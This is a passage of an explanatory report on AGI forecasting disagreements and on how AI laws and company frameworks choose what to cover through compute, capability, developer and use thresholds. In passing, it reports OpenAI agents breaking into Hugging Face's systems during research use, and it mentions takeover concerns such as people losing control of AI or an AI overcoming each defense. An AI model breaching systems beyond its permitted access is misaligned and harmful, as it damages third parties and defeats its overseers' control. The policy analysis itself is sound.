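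In November the team turned to forecasting a superhuman AI researcher, one good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected it in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Using a single milestone makes such updates quick and easy to follow, but only people who think automating AI research would be enough to transform society can treat the date as a forecast of transformation.

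### RAND's cruxes and types of forecaster

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the differences between forecasts to three "cruxes", questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. The capability crux is whether larger versions of today's designs can reach AGI. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after matching people at key mental tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. People can combine the answers in different ways. For example, someone might expect very fast progress inside laboratories but slow change in hospitals and factories, which would leave the public with few signs of the progress.

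The review then describes typical combinations:

| Type of forecaster | Capability | Diffusion | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Today's designs are enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast, because AI speeds up research | AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | A few specific innovations needed | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
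| Paradigm-shift advocate, skeptical end | A new approach needed | No shared view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptic | Progress may be fast | Slow | May be fast in laboratories only | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic skeptics' date is for a different event, so averaging it with the others would be meaningless. The table also has no row for somebody who thinks a few narrow abilities would be enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may come before AGI, but their types classify opinions about AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts experts by the consequences they expect. In the "dominance" doctrine, the first country or company to build advanced enough AI gains overwhelming power over the rest. In the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of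 it. In the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning civilization. This last group includes both people who expect partial automation and people who expect nearly complete automation, whom RAND's capability crux would separate. Which scheme is better depends on the decision, since a defense ministry may care more about who gains power and a pension fund more about dates.

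Language models wrote most of the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues describe finding and correcting invented citations and confused concepts in the drafts, but some errors remained. In three places the review gives correct figures but attaches them to the wrong event, which is a serious fault in a comparison of forecasts. It says Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is far easier to meet than Grace and colleagues' "every task better and more cheaply". The review also reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but the question, in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), also counted substantial help to human mathematicians. Finally,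 it presents Cotra's 2050 as a date for AGI, although she was forecasting transformative AI.

### How much data could settle

Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society is mostly philosophical, so evidence may not settle its cruxes as it would factual questions. The two camps, which they call "transformationalists" and skeptics, disagree about whether anything other than a living brain can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

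Their history of the idea gives the argument some support. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction as evidence for a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological "Singularity" was more certain than the process that would cause it, and he considered the process "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but holds that one that improves faster always replaces it. No plateau could refute that claim, because a replacement might still be coming.

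The first of these disagreements hardly matters for transformative AI, because its definition depends on effects. Someone who denies that machines can think can still count the jobs they do. Disagreements about timing become testable once people name a date, such as 2040. Adams's prediction, for example, has already failed, but a prediction that AI will transform society "eventually" can never be proven wrong.

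The path of technology is harder to predict, because curves that end very differently can begin alike. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years the first is at 32 and the second at 31, a gap small enough for measurement error to hide. After ten years they are at 1,024 and about 506. Data will eventually distinguish the two, but possibly too late for anyone who had to choose in year five. Until then, people rely on their general view of how technologies develop, as Fisher and Severini say.

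*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much of the disagreement about AI risk is factual. It used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast and find the points where optimists and pessimists first parted ways. On existential risk, 40% of these points were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about what will happen and only 7% about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether society could recover from a failure.

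The study covers one podcast and arguments about risk, so its percentages may not hold for arguments about transformation. It also doesn't refute Fisher and Severini. The study classifies the question of whether new jobs will replace old ones, as they have before, as a forecast, but people's answers depend on how much they trust historical precedent. Employment figures could still settle that question eventually. LeCun and Yampolskiy's question about recovery is harder to settle, because the decisive test would be a catastrophe.

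In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts debate long-term risks for months, and they still disagreed substantially about AI. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so their records don't show which group to believe. Even if forecasters agreed, plenty of doubt would remain. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

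Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while AI's abilities were exceeding forecasts, LEAP experts who answered both times raised their estimate of AI's impact by only 0.2 of a level on Silver's scale. Fisher and Severini might take this as a sign that convictions about history outweigh new data, but people who think AI's impact depends on its use had little reason to change their forecasts, because better models are weak evidence of how fast hospitals will change. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast a lot within three months, after evidence about the one process it considers decisive.

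Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Fisher and Severini point out that expecting a transformation gives companies and governments a reason to race to be first. If they spend hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect transformative AI by 2035, it may arrive sooner than it otherwise would. The forecast's success would then be weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

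## How laws and company rules choose what to cover

A law either applies to a company or doesn't, so lawmakers can't divide their confidence among several kinds of AI as a forecaster can. They have to choose a target before anyone knows which systems matter. They usually choose a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go with what worries them. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, but the limit is much easier to apply than a rule that only requires safe driving, because drivers know whether they are obeying it and the police can enforce it.

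A rule about AI can easily restrict things its purpose gives no reason to restrict and also fail to restrict things it should. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock (2024) call a rule overinclusive if it does the first and underinclusive if it does the second.

### Four kinds of definition

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in his review for LawAI. He sorted them by whether they describe a system's form, how developers build it, its effect on society, or a critical capability. He also considered how well each kind would work in a law, where developers need to know in advance whether the law covers their model.

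Terms such as "AGI" describe the form of a system. These terms are familiar and don't tie a law to one method of building AI. They also let the public debate what companies openly say they are trying to build. But a law about AGI would first raise a dispute over whether AGI existed, and it wouldn't cover a dangerous system that was good at only one thing. Maas thinks a better term is often "foundation model", which means a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Such models already exist, and the term doesn't limit how capable they can be.

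Maas found at least 11 proposed paths to advanced AI, from scaling to copying the brain. If scaling leads to advanced AI, regulators can watch chips and training runs. If advanced AI requires a scientific breakthrough instead, a small team without much computing power could suddenly build a very powerful system while regulators were watching the large companies. A definition based on one path can fit current technology closely but may fail when the technology changes.

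LawAI's review suggests that terms that define AI by its effect on society, such as "transformative AI", suit research better than regulation, because people may recognize the effect only in retrospect. If a law required a license for transformative AI, a developer couldn't know whether to apply for one.

Maas considers critical capabilities the most promising basis for regulation. A rule could cover any model, whatever its design, that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. However, nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance, and such a rule needs a test for "substantial help". Some definitions avoid these problems by comparing models with one another. But if a law covers only models close to the best, the law stops covering a dangerous model once better ones appear, even though that model is as dangerous as before.

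### Proxies that failed

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to stop other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the rules covered any computer that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, so the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million, about 436 times the 1991 limit.

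By then the limit had a worse problem, because engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A country could buy machines below the limit and connect them, so no limit on a single machine could achieve the rule's purpose. The government still kept this type of limit until 2006. A law that applies to AI models one at a time could fail in the same way if the danger came from a group of them.

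The wording of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left a gap. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so by the usual reading it was never in orbit. The missile could have avoided American early-warning radar, and the United States had to extend its radar coverage. In 1979, the two countries agreed to ban such missiles.

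Lawmakers can also misjudge which technology will matter. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, which it expected to become common in homes. The law excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player six years later, a court found that the law didn't cover the player because it copied music from a hard drive.

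These cases show how proxies fail, but not how often, because Winter and Bullock chose them to illustrate failure. Winter and Bullock also don't compare new technologies with other fields, and many proxies, including speed limits, work well enough for decades. But AI does resemble the failed cases in that it is changing quickly and even its developers don't fully understand it.

### Thresholds for computing power

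The European Union and California both use training compute as a proxy for danger. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains.

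The European threshold is more flexible than California's. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, for instance after a warning from a panel of scientists. California's law does not cover models below its threshold, however dangerous they are. An earlier version of the bill was more flexible. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators then excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation.

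A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time in both directions. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model as capable as one that just reaches California's threshold today would need about a ninth as much computation in two years and about an eightieth in four, putting it well below the threshold. Companies will also keep training larger models, and many of those above the threshold may no longer be unusual. An analysis cited by JD Supra, a legal news site, projected around 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030.

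Regulators know about this problem. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. As of April 2026, it had not committed to doing so, although experts and governments had urged an update and dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

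Companies may also try to stay under a threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the worry that developers will stay just below 10^26 operations or structure their business to stay under the law's revenue limit. A leading company would have little reason to give up a better model to avoid some paperwork, but the temptation would be greater if the law required expensive safety measures.

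Neither threshold would cover a specialized biology tool such as AlphaFold, because both apply only to general models. To address this gap, a 2023 US executive order set a separate computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at a thousandth of the level for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Thresholds for capability

AI companies' own safety frameworks are closer to Maas's preferred approach. They list dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches them. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers abilities in biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also includes harmful manipulation. These lists cover the narrow route to transformation and the route through AI research, both of which a compute threshold addresses only indirectly.

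A company can apply such a threshold before it is certain that a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would probably have released the model without those protections.

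But the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and can revise both. SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and respond to serious incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). They must update this framework at least once a year. The state can penalize a company for breaking its published commitments, but vague commitments are harder to break. No California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

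The result of a capability test also depends on how it is run. For example, a threshold set between GPT-6 Astra's standard and adapted scores on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered the model with one setup but not the other. A developer who wants to avoid a rule has a reason to prefer the lower-scoring setup. More generally, tests become less informative once people have something to gain from the scores. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that replacing each worn-out test is not enough, and that regulators need ways to notice when their tests have stopped working.

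### Rules for companies and rules for uses

A rule can apply to a developer as a whole instead of to each of its models, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test. Regulators can then look at how a company makes decisions, protects its secrets and uses AI internally. This matters most for the research route, where the important systems might never go on sale. Research use can also harm other companies, as when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases.

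However, revenue is a poor proxy for danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a very powerful model and sell nothing. It would still have to publish some information about the model but would not face the extra duties for large developers.

Rules can also target uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The same language model can be used to write a poem or reject a loan application, and only the loan decision needs an appeals process. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends focusing on use cases and impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* describes some critics who go further and argue that restricting models holds back useful products while doing little to prevent harm. Focusing on uses fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the effects of AI depend mostly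 on how people use it.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring. Amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 postponed most of the high-risk requirements. They also moved AI in machinery largely under separate machinery rules, with new requirements due to apply from August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Act exempts all military uses, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

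| Target | Main examples in December 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act (10^25 operations) and SB 53 (10^26), both enforceable | Specialized biology tools, efficient new designs, groups of smaller models |
| Capability | Companies' safety frameworks, which SB 53 makes large developers publish | Abilities that nobody thought to test, and gradual change through ordinary AI |
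| Developer | SB 53's extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Small laboratories, and people who modify a model after its release |
| Use | EU bans in force, most high-risk requirements postponed | AI research inside a company, armies, and criminals who ignore the rules |

A rule that covers the right system may still miss some of its important effects. Any AI that could do nearly all human work would probably come from a company that SB 53 already regulates. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence don't happen in a single incident, so other laws, such as those on taxes, elections and competition, would have to deal with them.

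New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### What a second test would change

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 75 models, including 15 dangerous ones. It misses five of the 20 dangerous models (25%), and 60 of the 75 models it covers (80%) are harmless.

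A regulator could add a capability test. Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and takes an expert two weeks per model. If the regulator tests the 75 models above the threshold and exempts those the test doesn't flag, the law still covers 12 of the 15 dangerous models and 6 of the 60 harmless ones. If each developer has one model, the law burdens 18 developers instead of 75, but it misses eight dangerous models instead of five.

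The regulator could instead keep all 75 under the law and use the test to look for dangerous models below the threshold. It would find four of the remaining five dangerous models but wrongly flag 92 of the 920 harmless ones. Testing all 925 would take 1,850 weeks of work. The regulator could reduce that work by testing only models with some warning sign, such as training on data about viruses. If 45 models had such a sign, including all five dangerous ones, the regulator would find the same four with 90 weeks of work.

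| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Share of covered models that are harmless | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 75 | 5 | 80% | 0 |
| Threshold, with a test to exempt models | 18 | 8 | 33% | 150 |
| Threshold, plus a test of every other model | 171 | 1 | 89% | 1,850 |
| Threshold, plus a test of 45 suspicious models | 83 | 1 | 77% | 90 |

The last rule looks best only because the warning signs pointed to every dangerous model. If they had pointed to none, the regulator would have spent 90 weeks without finding any. Real regulators also don't know how many models are dangerous, so they can't fill in the column of missed models.

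The best rule depends on what the law requires of covered developers. If they only have to publish a report, covering 60 harmless models adds little burden. If they have to wait a year for a license, the burden is enormous, and a test that exempts harmless models may be worth the risk. It also matters which dangerous models a rule misses. If all five missed models are specialized biology tools, the threshold covers 75% of the dangerous models but none of the dangerous biology tools.

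The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people just before the new powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all of them did nothing but run this test, they would need about a month for the 75 models above the threshold and about a year for the 925 below it. The Commission's new powers will do little about dangerous models that nobody has time to examine. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

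### Acting before the answer is known

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The failed proxies support the concern about acting early. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes the common belief that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking. Bad rules can also do harm that is hard to see. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) accepts that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned more polluting fuels instead.

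The case for acting early depends largely on how long it takes to prepare. A government may need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and pass laws. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it may finish too late. People also tend to underestimate exponential trends. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

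Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet imposing strict rules. They want governments to collect information from developers, protect employees who report dangers, learn to test models before release, share findings with allies, and write definitions that officials can update quickly. Most of these measures would help under several views of which AI systems could transform society. For example, an employee could warn of a runaway research program or a model that is dangerously good at biology, without the government having to predict which to expect.

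Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI starts causing $40 billion of harm a year. An unprepared government would take three years to stop it, and a prepared one would take six months. Preparation would prevent $100 billion of harm if the danger appears, or $10 billion on average, so it is well worth doing if it costs $1 billion. Strict rules imposed today might prevent the last six months of harm too, worth another $2 billion on average, but they wouldn't be worth it if they cost $15 billion in lost benefits.

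Winter and Bullock's approach is stronger for harms that build up over time than for those where most of the damage comes at once. Even a prepared government can't stop a pandemic that spreads around the world in two months if it needs six to respond. Precautions against that kind of danger only help if they are taken before it starts.

They also think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. That goes too far, because experts are scarce and money spent on testing chatbots can't also pay for vaccine factories. A government with the power to inspect and restrict AI could also use that power against its opponents, which matters if surveillance and political control are among the dangers.

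SB 53 follows a similar strategy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence for later laws. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can then check. This is a reasonable first step, though so far the companies produce most of the evidence. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdown.

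Governments can also decide in advance what would make them act. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks. They also recommend preparing for rapid AI progress the way defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first having to agree on how likely it is. They want forecasts to show how a decision would change the outcome, because a minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of disaster still doesn't know whether a proposed law would reduce it.

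A trigger is most useful if it's tied to an action announced in advance. For example, a government could announce that once AI does more than half of the research at any leading company, outside inspectors will start work there within 30 days. Companies could prepare, and officials wouldn't have to start debating their response in a crisis. The government would need data that the company can't withhold. It would also need separate triggers for biology, computer security and employment, because AI could transform society through one of these routes without setting off a trigger designed for another.

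Some protections work without anyone identifying which AI system is dangerous. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can keep running after any AI attacks its computers, or during an ordinary power cut. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would help against both natural and engineered diseases, and unemployment insurance supports people who lose their jobs to any kind of machine. These measures are worth having even if AI never transforms society. But they offer little protection against a government that uses AI to stay in power forever, or against an AI that can overcome each defense as people build it.
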